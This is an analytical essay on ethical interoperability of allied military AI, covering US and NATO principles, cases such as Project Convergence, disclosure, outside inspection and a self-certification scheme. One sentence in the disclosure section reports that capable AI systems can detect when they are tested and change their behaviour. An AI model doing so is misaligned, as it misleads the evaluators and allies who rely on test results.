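# David Danks and Daniel Trusilo on Ethical Interoperability in Allied Military AI

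## What an ally must establish before using another country's AI

Armed forces that operate together constantly share radio links, satellite pictures, target lists and, increasingly, the AI software that sorts through them. Several defence organisations have adopted ethical principles for AI, including the US Department of Defense in February 2020 and NATO in October 2021, but these principles are similar, not identical. Before using an ally's AI system, or acting on a report it produced, a country must therefore establish whether the system meets the country's own principles as well as the builder's.

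David Danks and Daniel Trusilo named this problem in "The Challenge of Ethical Interoperability" (*Digital Society*, 2022). Danks moved to the University of Virginia in January 2026. He is a distinguished professor of philosophy, artificial intelligence and data science there, according to the Jefferson Scholars Foundation's *Foundation-funded professor explores who's responsible when AI gets it wrong* (2026). Trusilo is a former US Army officer who studies the ethics of AI in armed conflict. He is a fellow of the St. Gallen Collegium in Switzerland, according to its *Daniel Trusilo interviewed by ZEIT Online on the ethics of AI* (2026).

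Danks and Trusilo distinguish the originator, the organisation that builds or supplies an AI system, from the adopter, the organisation that wants to use the system or its outputs. The system is ethically interoperable when the adopter can do so consistently with its own ethical principles.

Danks and Trusilo argue that a country has to assess an ally's AI even if it uses only the system's outputs. In their example, two countries are hunting a terrorist network together. One filters electronic communications with a semi-autonomous language-processing system and passes on what it finds. The other never touches the software, but it should cooperate only if it can determine that the system and the intelligence it produces follow the second country's own principles for responsible use. Otherwise, any organisation could escape its principles through what they call ethical outsourcing, by letting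 somebody else build and run the offending system.

Organisations that state their principles in the same words can also weigh them differently. Two ministries may both want systems to be reliable and explainable, but if the more accurate of two models is harder to explain, one ministry may accept it and the other refuse. The adopter has to know how well the system satisfies the principles as the adopter itself interprets and weighs them.

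Ethical interoperability is distinct from technical and legal interoperability. Technical interoperability, the ability of systems to connect, exchange data and work together, has traditionally taken up most of the effort in coalition planning. Legal interoperability is the ability of forces with different legal obligations to operate together lawfully. For example, Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions sets out how members such as Britain may take part in joint operations with non-members such as the United States. An AI targeting aid could connect to the adopter's network and break no law in either country, yet still be too opaque if the adopter's principles require its staff to understand how the system works.

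### The American and NATO principles

The US Defense Department's list has five principles and NATO's has six. Matched by subject, they look like this.

| Subject | US Department of Defense, 2020 | NATO, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | No separate principle | **Lawfulness**: development and use follow national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law as applicable |
| People's responsibility | **Responsible**: personnel exercise appropriate judgement and care and remain responsible | **Responsibility and accountability**: the same, with clear human responsibility so that somebody is accountable |
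| Bias | **Equitable**: deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias | **Bias mitigation**: proactive steps to minimise it, in applications and in data sets |
| Understanding | **Traceable**: relevant personnel understand the technology; methods and data sources are auditable | **Explainability and traceability**: applications are appropriately understandable and transparent |
| Testing | **Reliable**: well-defined uses, with testing across the whole life cycle | **Reliability**: the same, including through NATO or national certification |
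| Control | **Governable**: people can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways | **Governability**: the same, with appropriate human-machine interaction |

NATO's list mostly restates the American one at greater length. Its clearest addition is lawfulness as a separate principle. The practical difference may be small, because the Pentagon had treated the law of war as the foundation for its principles. NATO also names accountability and explainability, which the American headings leave implicit.

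NATO said it wanted its six principles to help allies work together, but the same document states that they "do not affect or supersede existing obligations and commitments, both national and international". The principles are therefore a minimum. A system can meet all six and still fail an ally's national principles, and the adopter then has to follow the national ones.

An American AI system could satisfy NATO and still fall short of what a French report requires. *Artificial Intelligence in Support of Defence*, published in 2019 by the French defence ministry's AI task force, tied trustworthy AI to the state's ability to audit both the algorithms and the data that trained them. According to the report, digital sovereignty involves "controlling the algorithms and their configuration, and the governance of data". An American system might be lawful, well tested, explainable to its operators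 and easy to switch off, but French auditors might never get to inspect its algorithms or training data.

Danks and Trusilo conceded that few defence organisations had officially adopted a set of principles for ethical AI. They drew on a 2021 survey by Zoe Stanley-Lockman for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which sorted key allies by whether their views on ethical military AI were articulated, emerging or nascent. The British ministry published a set of principles in June 2022, shortly before Danks and Trusilo's paper appeared. For other countries, the two relied on government documents that they thought indicated how a ministry would decide, whether or not the documents were binding, and their first main case depends heavily on that choice.

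### Australian aircraft and American battle-management data

The Royal Australian Air Force has a modernisation programme, Plan Jericho, that would use AI to combine information from many advanced sensors at machine speed. The US Air Force and Space Force have been developing the Advanced Battle Management System, which relies on AI to process data and share it across the services. In a coalition air campaign, the American system would presumably take in satellite imagery, process it, and send data and recommendations to Australian aircraft. Engineers can make that link work, but Danks and Trusilo ask whether the Australians may use what they receive.

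For the Australian principles, Danks and Trusilo use *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, which Kate Devitt and colleagues wrote for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group in 2020. The Method has five facets: responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability. Under trust, it raises sovereign capability and warns that too little investment in Australian AI could weaken the country's ability to make good, independent decisions. Devitt and Damian Copeland are firmer in a later paper, where they make trust in an AI system conditional on its being safe and secure within a supply chain that Australia controls. Danks and Trusilo infer that the Australian air force would need significant control over the American system before it could ethically use the output. The United States would presumably never grant that control. They add that even a weaker demand, for detailed knowledge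 of the algorithms and training data, would probably conflict with American secrecy.

The case is weak, though. The Method is a workshop report that disclaims official status, so an Australian commander who used American recommendations without sovereign control would be going against its advice but would break no rule of the Australian Defence Force. Also, the sentence about investment is about a worry over Australian capability. Reading it as a condition on every use of allied AI goes further, and Australian practice does not obviously support that reading, since the Australian navy already relies on the American Aegis combat system.

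The Method has still had some practical influence. *A method for ethical AI in Defence* (2022), a case study that shares its title, describes how the developers of Athena AI, a system that supports targeting decisions, worked through each of the Method's facets. They designed the system so that humans bear the legal and ethical responsibility for decisions. They also worked with a firm of weapons-law specialists on an assurance framework meant to get the system through an Article 36 review, the legal check that states carry out on new weapons. Researchers were also mapping the Method and Australia's official military ethics doctrine to derive evaluation metrics.

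The Australian case works best as a hypothetical. If Australia adopted a principle of sovereign control in the strong sense, its forces could hardly use American battle-management output. The case would be stronger if France were the adopting country, because a French ministry's own task force has explicitly demanded control. Danks and Trusilo separately address the objection that such a demand rules out cooperation altogether.

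### Intelligence imagery and Army guns

The second case is a real exercise involving a single country. In late summer 2020 the US Army held the first Project Convergence, an experiment in passing information very quickly from sensors to weapons. According to the open reports that Danks and Trusilo used, an AI system run by the US intelligence community analysed satellite imagery and identified target locations. The processed data went to a Defense Department command-and-control element, which sent targeting data to an Army fire direction centre, the unit that tells gun crews where to aim. The whole process took less than twenty seconds.

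The Army works under the Defense Department's principles, so any AI system it uses, even indirectly, must be governable. The intelligence community has its own principles, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued in July 2020, and they do not include governability. Analysts there could consider their job done once they had established that the system's analyses were reliable, particularly since no human life was directly at stake in their own work, although lives were plainly at stake for the gunners downstream. The system might therefore satisfy the originator's principles but not the adopter's, even if the technical link worked perfectly.

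Danks and Trusilo say only that this example potentially represents a failure. In a note they add that it would have been unreasonable to expect ethical interoperability at the time, because the Defense Department had approved its principles six months before the exercise and the intelligence community only one month before. They also allow that operators may have been able to deactivate the imagery system in the way governability requires, though nobody outside the exercise knows whether they could.

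The two sets of principles are also closer than the lists suggest. A framework that the intelligence office published alongside its principles asks agencies to identify people with the authority to modify, limit or stop a system. Danks and Trusilo answer that this requirement comes from responsibility and accountability, not governability. That is true, but an officer who needs the system stopped will care more about who has that authority than about which principle it comes from. In Project Convergence, that person would have worked for the intelligence community, even though the shells belonged to the Army.

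Danks and Trusilo say that the Army would meet its requirement if it could at least disconnect the imagery system from its targeting decisions. The Army can apparently always do that by ignoring the feed, but it may have no way to notice, within twenty seconds, that a system it does not run has begun to misbehave. They come close to this point later, when they suggest that the Army could satisfy governability by monitoring the intelligence system's performance without directly controlling it, provided that the two organisations coordinate closely. Somebody would still have to check the other four principles, they add. On that reading, an adopter needs to be able to monitor the system more than it needs to be able to disconnect it, and secrecy affects how much one organisation will let another see.

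Danks and Trusilo expected the problem to grow as other nations joined Project Convergence. British and Australian forces took part in the exercise in late 2022.

### Where the principles stand in late 2026

NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024, keeping the six principles and putting more weight on generative AI and on building up testing and evaluation across the alliance. The clause about national commitments is therefore still as important as it was.

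The larger changes have come from the United States. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for his department, which now also calls itself the Department of War. The strategy requires vendors to let the military put their models to "any lawful use" and, as Arms Control Today reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. A dispute with the AI company Anthropic over such terms followed within weeks. The strategy also changed the meaning of "responsible AI". In 2020 "responsible" referred to the judgement and care of the people using a system, but the strategy applies it to the models, which are to be free of ideological "tuning" and of usage policies that could limit lawful military applications.

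Danks and Trusilo assume throughout that a system has passed its originator's ethical review, since the originator would presumably not use it otherwise. "Any lawful use" is a legal standard, so it gives an adopter some help with legal interoperability but almost no information about bias or traceability. If the American review comes to cover little beyond legality, allies will be less reassured that an American system has passed it than they were in 2022.

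The five principles of 2020 are still part of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Breaking Defense reported that the January 2023 revision of the directive incorporated the text of the principles, and in March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still described the directive as requiring that the use of AI in such weapons "will be consistent with the DOD AI Ethical Principles".

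It is unclear how long that will last. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Department of Defense 90 days to update its directive, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but as of 2 December there were no reports that the department had issued the update, so the 2023 directive remains the latest public version. NOTUS reports in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that a bill in Congress would write some of the directive's testing rules into law.

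The new directive has to fit the policy in the memorandum, which overlaps only partly with the 2020 principles. The policy calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and it holds commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use and civil liberties. It has no close counterpart to the principle of traceability, and it forbids only ideological bias. It mentions allies once, as possible recipients of American findings about threatening foreign AI.

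The memorandum helps more in the Project Convergence case. It covers both the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, so the originator in that case now has a duty of control that it lacked in 2020. But the White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed", which is looser than the power to disengage or deactivate the system. The definition also doesn't require the receiving organisation to have this ability, so an intelligence agency could comply in full without giving the Army's gunners any more control than they had before. There should also be more occasions for such problems, since the memorandum requires the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to set up joint exchanges of data and AI models.

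Broadening the definition of a weapon could help the gunners more. In *Defining Autonomy*, the Washington think tank CSIS argues that the software which fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. If the updated directive adopted that definition and kept the ethical principles, the imagery AI at the start of the chain could fall under the same rules as the gun.

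### No recorded refusal

There is no publicly documented case of an ally declining another country's military AI system, or its outputs, because the system failed the ally's ethical principles, and Danks and Trusilo do not offer one. Their Australian case is a projection, and their American case is an exercise that went ahead.

The silence is weak evidence that the problem is unreal. Coalition arrangements are largely secret, and a government that doubted an ally's software would have good reason to raise its concerns quietly or cite a technical problem. Published ethical analysis of particular systems is also scarce. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) argues that the discussion still neglects specific military applications and mostly borrows from civilian guidelines. But the silence could also mean that adopters seldom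 ask about the ethics of an ally's system.

Allies can also object by denying a country's forces access to their bases and airspace. In June 2026, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the Pentagon about the rush to rewrite Directive 3000.09. He warned that incidents involving hastily fielded systems could lead other countries to restrict or revoke American access, basing or overflight rights, and that adversaries might provoke such incidents for that reason (Gallego 2026).

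## Checking an ally's AI through shared principles or disclosure

An adopter that takes its principles seriously has to find out whether an ally's system meets them. Danks and Trusilo consider several ways to do this and conclude that none of them is enough. The adopter and the originator could agree on one set of principles, or at least one vocabulary, so that a system that passes in one country also passes in the other. They could follow the same development and testing procedures. Or the originator could disclose enough about the system for the adopter to judge it.

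### Common principles and a common vocabulary

One argument for common principles is about engineering. Before NATO adopted its principles, the Washington think tank CEPA argued that developers need answers to ethical questions early, because the answers affect which data they use, how they label it and what outcome they treat as acceptable. If each ally answers these questions separately, their systems will differ technically too. One state may then field a system that another cannot use, and a joint operation may become impossible. CEPA wanted NATO to settle the principles first and then base its standardisation agreements and training on them.

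NATO adopted principles, but allies can still interpret the same words differently, so others have asked for common definitions. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) is a non-binding white paper by volunteers from industry, universities and defence ministries. It recommends glossaries with standard definitions, a defence-specific taxonomy of AI terms and a common ethical reference that covers a system's whole design life cycle. Warner and Romansky's *The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration* (2026) calls for a common way to talk about military AI across services, agencies and countries. They think missing definitions and unreliable data hinder governance more than advanced weapons do. The Royal Australian Air Force, the adopter in Danks and Trusilo's first case, recommended the article to its personnel within two weeks.

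Loose terms can mislead commanders. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Precision in Words, Precision in Warfare* gives the example of a system that people call "autonomous" although it depends on a remote operator. A commander may wrongly expect it to keep working when the enemy disrupts communications.

Prestes, Sánchez-Pi and Martinez (2025), in *Effective Governance Through Precise Common Understanding*, make the most detailed case for precise terms. Suppose a treaty bans AI systems that behave in a certain way, but defines AI as software that learns from data. The ban would not cover an expert system that follows rules written by a human specialist, even if it behaved that way. Prestes and colleagues add that people who understand the field differently will always find counterexamples, and that this delays consensus.

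Danks and Trusilo doubt that a common language will emerge. They point out that even outside defence, words such as "privacy" and "security" have no universally accepted meaning, and that no more precise vocabulary exists for translating every set of principles.

They return to the subject when they defend their own proposal, under which allies would agree on safe cases and each keep its own principles. One objection is that this would remove the pressure on allies to negotiate a single standard for military AI. Danks and Trusilo reply that one may be out of reach, since even the NATO principles defer to national commitments. They add that negotiators have sometimes called for shared terminology as a delaying tactic, and that progress in fields such as cybersecurity has come mainly from agreements about specific cases.

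Later evidence supports their doubts about a common language. Richard (2026), in *A Shared Vocabulary for Military AI*, summarises a May 2026 UN webinar where panellists said that communities differ in how they use terms such as trust, reliability, accuracy, autonomy and meaningful human control. One panellist noted that the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 relies on "appropriate human judgment", which American allies may define differently. Speakers also said that multilateral talks can produce broad agreement on a text's words but "persistent disagreement on what those words require in practice".

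Attempts to write the definitions down have met similar problems. The experts who prepared the second edition of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council's *EU-US Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* set aside comments on terms that the first edition had listed as "pending" because they lacked a fixed definition. According to CSET, standardising the language of responsible AI was still a foundational task even within the Pentagon after it had adopted its principles. Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that the US government has also changed its name for the technology, from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", although some experts call the new term more aspirational than accurate.

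The claims about delay and cybersecurity are weaker, because Danks and Trusilo name no negotiation that supports them, and Prestes and colleagues blame delay on the opposite cause, the lack of agreed terms. Which of them is right probably depends on what the parties are negotiating. A treaty that bans a class of systems has to define the class. But two allies can decide whether one imagery system may send targets to one artillery unit without defining AI. They still need some common vocabulary to describe the system and its use precisely enough to mean the same thing, though a much smaller one.

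### Common procedures

The European Defence Agency's white paper itself criticises lists of principles. It argues that the available lists omit values that matter in defence, such as proportionality and self-protection, and don't help developers when two values conflict. It favours a standard procedure, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000, in which a project team first describes how the system will operate and whom it will affect. The team and those stakeholders then identify and rank the values at stake. Finally, the team turns the ranked values into requirements, meets each one with a software function or an organisational measure, and assesses the risk that the system will fail to meet them.

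Danks and Trusilo accept that shared best practices make allies more likely to work in similar ways. They mention the guidelines of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. But an originator that follows the same procedure as the adopter still applies its own principles and values at every step, so the adopter learns only that the system satisfies those principles and values.

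The white paper's preferred standard illustrates this problem because it deliberately supplies no list of values. Two ministries could both follow it perfectly, rank values differently, and each end up with a compliant system that the other would reject.

Even a much more prescriptive procedure would leave room for such differences. Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024), in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, reviewed the literature on AI governance and found five places where writers of guidance make value judgements: the model of the system's life cycle, the choice of stakeholders, the goals of accountability, the audit requirements, and the mechanisms for transparency and traceability. They warn, for example, that an organisation which measures compliance only with numbers is likely to get superficial compliance. They also criticise the Defense Innovation Unit for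 asking developers whether they have clearly defined their tasks without saying what counts as clear. An American team and a French team could both answer yes while applying different standards of clarity.

Common procedures help more where a principle can be expressed as a measurable threshold. Some panellists at the UN webinar argued that existing military safety standards contain thresholds that AI systems should have to meet. If two allies agree on a test and a pass mark for reliability, each can use the other's results. But they still have to decide how much reliability to give up for a system that is easier to explain.

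### Disclosing how the system behaves

Danks and Trusilo focus mostly on a third approach, in which the originator discloses the system's operating characteristics. These describe how the system behaves across different conditions, including when it fails. The adopter would work out which characteristics its own principles require, permit or forbid, and then check the disclosed characteristics against that list. Neither side would have to accept the other's definitions.

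Danks and Trusilo compare this with what philosophers call "consequentializing" a moral theory. One theory might forbid lying because it breaks a duty, and another because an honest person would not do it. To find out whether the theories differ in practice, a philosopher can restate each as a ranking of possible outcomes and compare the rankings. If they match, the theories recommend the same actions, though for different reasons. Similarly, two ministries might never agree on what "reliable" means and still find that they would accept and reject the same systems. Danks and Trusilo acknowledge that a moral theory is more than the outcomes it favours, and that an AI system is more than its operating characteristics, but comparing outcomes or characteristics can still reveal practical disagreements.

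Danks and Trusilo also expect behaviour to be easier to disclose than design. Secrecy usually protects methods and mechanisms, and an ally can often observe what a system does anyway. How well the approach works depends on how much the description of behaviour has to include.

**The technology alone.** The originator could disclose only how the software and hardware perform, such as benchmark scores or a formal proof that the software does what its designers specified. It could keep the code secret and let the adopter or a trusted third party run the tests. Radios are a precedent, since an ally can confirm without opening a radio that it transmits properly and causes no interference. If the same were true of AI, the adopter could establish ethical interoperability with almost no extra work, because developers already publish such results in standard formats.

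But most ethical principles concern more than the technology. The same code could be governable in a unit where an operator reviews every target and can cut the feed, but not in one where targets go straight to the guns. Danks and Trusilo add that even radios are interoperable only if the people using them share a language and operating practices.

Benchmark scores are also limited evidence of reliability. A panellist at the UN webinar explained that accuracy is the share of correct predictions on a particular test set, so it is informative only about conditions that resemble the test. But a commander needs to anticipate how the system will behave in all the conditions he may face. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* that the most capable AI systems can increasingly detect when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour.

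**The sociotechnical system.** The originator could also describe the people who work with the AI, the procedures they follow and the setting in which it operates. Much of this information is not very sensitive. For example, an intelligence agency could describe its procedures in general terms to show that its staff can stop collecting images when the AI fails.

Danks and Trusilo worry that no general-purpose formal language exists for describing organisations and their practices, so the adopter may misunderstand the description and wrongly conclude that the system satisfies its principles. They thought research might solve this, and there has been some progress. Prestes and colleagues describe IEEE 7007, a standard built on ontologies, which are formal models that a computer can process. These define concepts, the relationships between them and rules that limit how people can interpret them.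 For example, in IEEE 7007 an agent applies a plan, the plan consists of actions and must satisfy norms, and a group such as a government influences which norms apply. Prestes and colleagues also sketch a version for military tasks that records their goals, legal requirements and level of command. But they concede that the existing standards cover relatively few terms, most of them generic. Two armies would still have to agree on what counts as "unintended behaviour" by a targeting aid.

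Even a perfect language for describing a system would leave out its history if it covered only the system as it is today. The Pentagon's principle of governability refers to a system's "intended function", which can depend on the problem its developers set out to solve. Its principle of reliability requires testing across the entire life cycle. The Australian Method's facet of trust depends on the supply chain and on earlier tests. An originator could state that it had tested the system at every stage and reveal almost nothing secret, but without the test records the adopter would have to trust that statement.

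Danks and Trusilo therefore consider a description of the system's whole life cycle, from the first idea through design, development, deployment and use to later revisions. They admit that this goes far beyond what "operating characteristics" usually means. If the Australian air force knew everything that American developers had done to build and test a satellite-imagery system, it could almost surely judge the output by Australian principles.

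Danks and Trusilo think originators will almost never share that much. Defence and security organisations keep secrets even from others in the same government, and contractors have intellectual property to protect. They also note that the Defense Innovation Unit's case studies describe design decisions only in general, qualitative terms. This is weak evidence, because the studies were public, and governments tell close allies things they would never publish.

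A better reason to expect secrecy comes from an observation by Papakonstantinou and colleagues that a company which documents its system's limitations gives regulators, plaintiffs and competitors a guide to its weaknesses, while a company that discloses little avoids that risk. The risk is greater for a defence ministry, since an enemy could exploit a leaked list of the conditions in which a targeting aid fails. This also counts against Danks and Trusilo's hope that behaviour is easy to disclose, because operating characteristics include failures, which an originator may guard as closely as its code.

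### The argument in steps

The conflict is between verification and secrecy: the adopter can't verify the system without information that the originator has legitimate reasons to withhold. Danks and Trusilo conclude that the originator has to do the checking on the adopter's behalf. Their argument can be set out like this:

1. An adopter should use a system only if somebody has established that it satisfies the adopter's principles, as the adopter interprets and weighs them.
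2. Establishing this requires detailed information about the system's whole life cycle.
3. The originator will almost never give the adopter that information.
4. Nobody except the originator and the adopter can do the checking.
5. Therefore, if the adopter is to use the system at all, the originator has to do the checking.

Premise 2 is too strong as a claim about every principle. Governability may need only the monitoring and close coordination that Danks and Trusilo suggest for Project Convergence, and an adopter could observe these in joint training. The adopter would need the developers' records mainly to check reliability, where the data came from, and what steps the developers took against bias. Danks and Trusilo allow for this at the end of their paper when they say that auditing and verification can reduce how much the adopter has to take on trust, though they don't say by how much.

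Danks and Trusilo don't state premise 4, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. They mention that a trusted third party could run performance tests, but don't consider in any detail whether one could inspect a military system's whole life cycle.

### Could an outside inspector do the checking?

The originator could give an inspector the necessary security clearance. The inspector would examine the design records, training data and test results, and tell the adopter only whether the system met the adopter's principles. This would weaken premise 4 without affecting the other premises. The originator could still refuse to show the adopter anything.

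Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue for outside inspection in commercial markets. They want developers to test their own models, but say that developers "cannot earn trust through self-attestation". An independent certifier would examine the deployed system as well as the model, including how the developer obtained the data, trained the model, monitored its performance and handled incidents. Leading AI companies already produce much of this evidence, so the certifier would mostly have to verify it and make it comparable. Their precedent is SOC 2, an auditing standard for how service companies protect customer data. Corporate buyers began to demand an independent audit before signing a contract, and the standard spread without a law requiring it. Several panellists at the UN webinar also wanted independent assessment of military AI, because the companies that build and sell the systems increasingly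 drive the testing.

An adopter could not use the commercial model without a major change. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want standardised results so that buyers can rank systems. A standard certificate would show the French ministry whether an American system met the certifier's criteria rather than France's, which is also the weakness of a common procedure. The inspector would have to apply French principles, weighed as France instructs, and then repeat the inspection for any ally with different priorities.

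It would also be hard to find an inspector whom both governments trust. The originator decides who gets a clearance, and the adopter may doubt that an inspector from the originator's country is independent. The originator, in turn, may fear that an inspector from the adopter's country will share its secrets with the adopter's government. NATO could perhaps employ the inspectors, since its principle of reliability already mentions NATO certification, but the originator would still have to trust the alliance with some of its most sensitive records.

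Papakonstantinou and colleagues recognise that industry can capture its certifiers. Their remedies include public-interest governance, independent oversight and transparency about methods and conflicts of interest. Military secrecy would rule out much of that transparency, so an adopter would be less able than a commercial buyer to notice that the originator had captured an inspector.

Inspectors would also have little power to insist on access. Corporate buyers could demand SOC 2 audits because they could take their business elsewhere. An ally that buys a weapon might have similar leverage, but one that receives free intelligence from a much stronger partner has very little. Even after agreeing to an outside audit, the hiring-software company pymetrics withheld some details of its system's development from the auditors. A state could do the same and cite national security, and no higher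 authority could overrule it. An inspector who approved a system would also have to return after any major change to the model or its use.

Allies who could agree on an inspector would still benefit from having one, because the inspector would have less to gain from a favourable verdict than the originator. Inspections could start with reliability, where the inspector would have test records to check. The adopter would have to take the originator's word about any records the inspector was not allowed to see.

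## Agreeing on safe cases and letting the builder certify

Danks and Trusilo accept that the adopter will have to take the originator's word for something, but they try to limit how much. The originator would only have to say whether its system belongs to a class of cases that both countries already consider safe, without working out how the other country weighs reliability against explainability.

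Danks and Trusilo start by observing that different sets of principles overlap a great deal in practice. Essentially every defence organisation would allow well-designed software that schedules vehicle maintenance. Similarly, nearly every ethical theory permits rescuing someone who is drowning, though the theories may disagree about whether the rescue is obligatory.

The procedure has four steps:

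1. Each ally reviews AI systems against its own principles, as it interprets and weighs them. Danks and Trusilo assume that every participant already has a way of doing this.
2. The allies negotiate a Low-EPR zone (EPR stands for ethical principles risk). The zone consists of systems, uses and contexts that every party considers highly unlikely to violate its own principles. The negotiators discuss kinds of system, so nobody has to disclose a real algorithm.
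3. An originator that wants to share a system checks whether it lies inside the zone and, if so, declares that it does. This declaration is the self-certification.
4. The adopter relies on the declaration and uses the system or its outputs.

Each group of allies would have its own zone, so NATO's might differ from that of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Some systems that the adopter could acceptably use would fall outside the zone, but Danks and Trusilo think it better to lose those than to risk a violation. Allies who can tolerate more risk can negotiate a wider zone.

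Danks and Trusilo compare Low-EPR certificates with Article 36 weapons reviews, since in both cases a state vouches for its own system. But an Article 36 review is a separate procedure, covers only legality, and is supposed to reassure all nations, including adversaries. A Low-EPR certificate would come from the originator's ordinary internal review, state only that a violation is unlikely, and go only to the parties to the agreement.

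### Risky weapons and harmless software

A system can be dangerous and still pose little risk of violating anybody's principles. Danks and Trusilo's example is the US Navy's Aegis Combat System, which helps crews defend ships and supports life-or-death decisions. Japan, Spain, Norway, South Korea and Australia use it too. Danks and Trusilo think it would probably satisfy all these countries' principles because it is "highly explainable, controllable, transparent, and unbiased". Their opposite example is a tool that helps a personnel office choose whom to promote. It does comparatively little harm and a human makes the decision, but it could be too biased and opaque to satisfy most principles.

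The distinction is sound, but Aegis is an awkward example. On 3 July 1988 an Aegis cruiser, the USS Vincennes, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, initially said that the airliner had been diving outside its normal air corridor. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation found that it had been climbing inside the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Sailors under combat pressure had misread the radar data and given their captain faulty information, according to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*.

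Those findings partly support Danks and Trusilo, since they blame the crew and not the machine. But the Pentagon also decided to modify the displays of critical information about approaching targets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. That suggests the system was harder to understand in combat than "highly explainable" implies. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that procurement officials and contractors made decisions in developing the software that set its users up to fail. Human control may even have made things worse. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, suggests that Aegis might have identified the airliner as friendly if the crew had used its automatic mode.

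There was also little accountability. The Navy planned no disciplinary action. The memorandum approving the findings, in the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), said an administrative censure should be withdrawn.

The 1988 accident supports Danks and Trusilo's own view that conformity depends on the whole sociotechnical system, though one accident doesn't show that Aegis violates anybody's principles today. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, which compares the Navy's Aegis with the Army's Patriot missile system, likewise finds that organisations can use the same tools in very different ways. A certificate for "Aegis" would therefore mean little unless it also covered the crew's training, the displays and the operating mode.

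Self-certification is difficult when an ally buys the equipment and runs it with its own crew, because the originator can't vouch for that crew. The certificate would have to list conditions for the adopter to meet. Self-certification works better for shared outputs, such as processed satellite images, because the originator runs everything until delivery.

### An invented example

In an invented example, allies A, B and C consider ten possible uses of AI. A accepts uses 1 to 8, B accepts 1 to 6 and 9, and C accepts 1 to 4, 7 and 9.

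| Parties to the zone | Uses inside it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 to 6 | 6 |
| A and C | 1 to 4, and 7 | 5 |
| B and C | 1 to 4, and 9 | 5 |
| A, B and C | 1 to 4 | 4 |

If A and B replaced their own zone with one that included C, they would lose uses 5 and 6. Allies can therefore share more by keeping several overlapping zones, but an originator might then have to certify the same system several times.

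A certificate can also be wrong. Suppose that 95% of the systems truly inside the zone conform to the adopter's principles, and that 50% of the wrongly certified ones happen to conform as well. If *q* is the share of certificates that are correct, then the share of certified systems that conform is

0.95*q* + 0.50(1 − *q*).

If 90% of certificates are correct, 90.5% of certified systems conform. If only 60% are correct, 77% conform, so nearly one certified system in four violates the adopter's principles even though the allies negotiated the zone well. The assumption that 50% of wrongly certified systems conform may be too high, because a dishonest originator has most reason to lie about its worst systems. If only 10% of them conform, 60% accuracy means that 61% of certified systems conform, and the adopter would not know any of these numbers.

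### Whether allies would agree, and what certificates reveal

International negotiations on military AI have a poor record, so these might fail too. Danks and Trusilo give three reasons for hope. Earlier talks focused on lethal systems, where disagreement is greatest, while these would look for cases everyone finds acceptable. A zone would not restrict what a country builds for itself. And the parties would be allies, or a military and its suppliers, who want to work together.

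They also cite NATO's agreement on its six principles as evidence that such talks can succeed. This is weak support, because NATO agreed on general wording and did not change national commitments, whereas a zone requires agreement on cases. Progress since then has been slow. The UK Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936) described how to ensure ethical interoperability with partners as "a live discussion". It added that a NATO review board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI, so allies had at least begun work on something more specific than principles.

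Another objection is that certificates could leak secrets. Danks and Trusilo reply that an originator offering a system has already revealed that the system exists, has certain capabilities and passed the originator's own review. The certificate adds only that the system is not one of the disputed cases.

Danks and Trusilo concede that comparing certificates could reveal more. In the invented example, if A certifies a system to B but cannot certify it to C, anybody who knows both zones can work out that the system is for use 5 or 6. They answer that neither the zones nor the certificates have to be public. But if A offers B a system without a certificate, B can still guess that it is for use 7 or 8, because B would have learned in the negotiations that A accepts those uses. The leak is small, but an originator with something sensitive to hide might prefer not to offer the system at all.

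### Whether the originator would check properly

An originator might certify a system carelessly, or lie. Danks and Trusilo reply that honest certification would take little extra work, since the originator's own ethical review would already have produced most of the necessary information. They add that an originator caught deceiving an ally would damage a valuable relationship, and that a contractor would risk losing customers.

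The threat of damage deters false certification only if the adopter can discover it, but the scheme exists because the adopter can't inspect the system. The adopter might discover a false certificate only after an accident. The threat also doesn't prevent honest mistakes, such as Crowe's first account of the Iranian airliner. The argument therefore depends mainly on the internal reviews.

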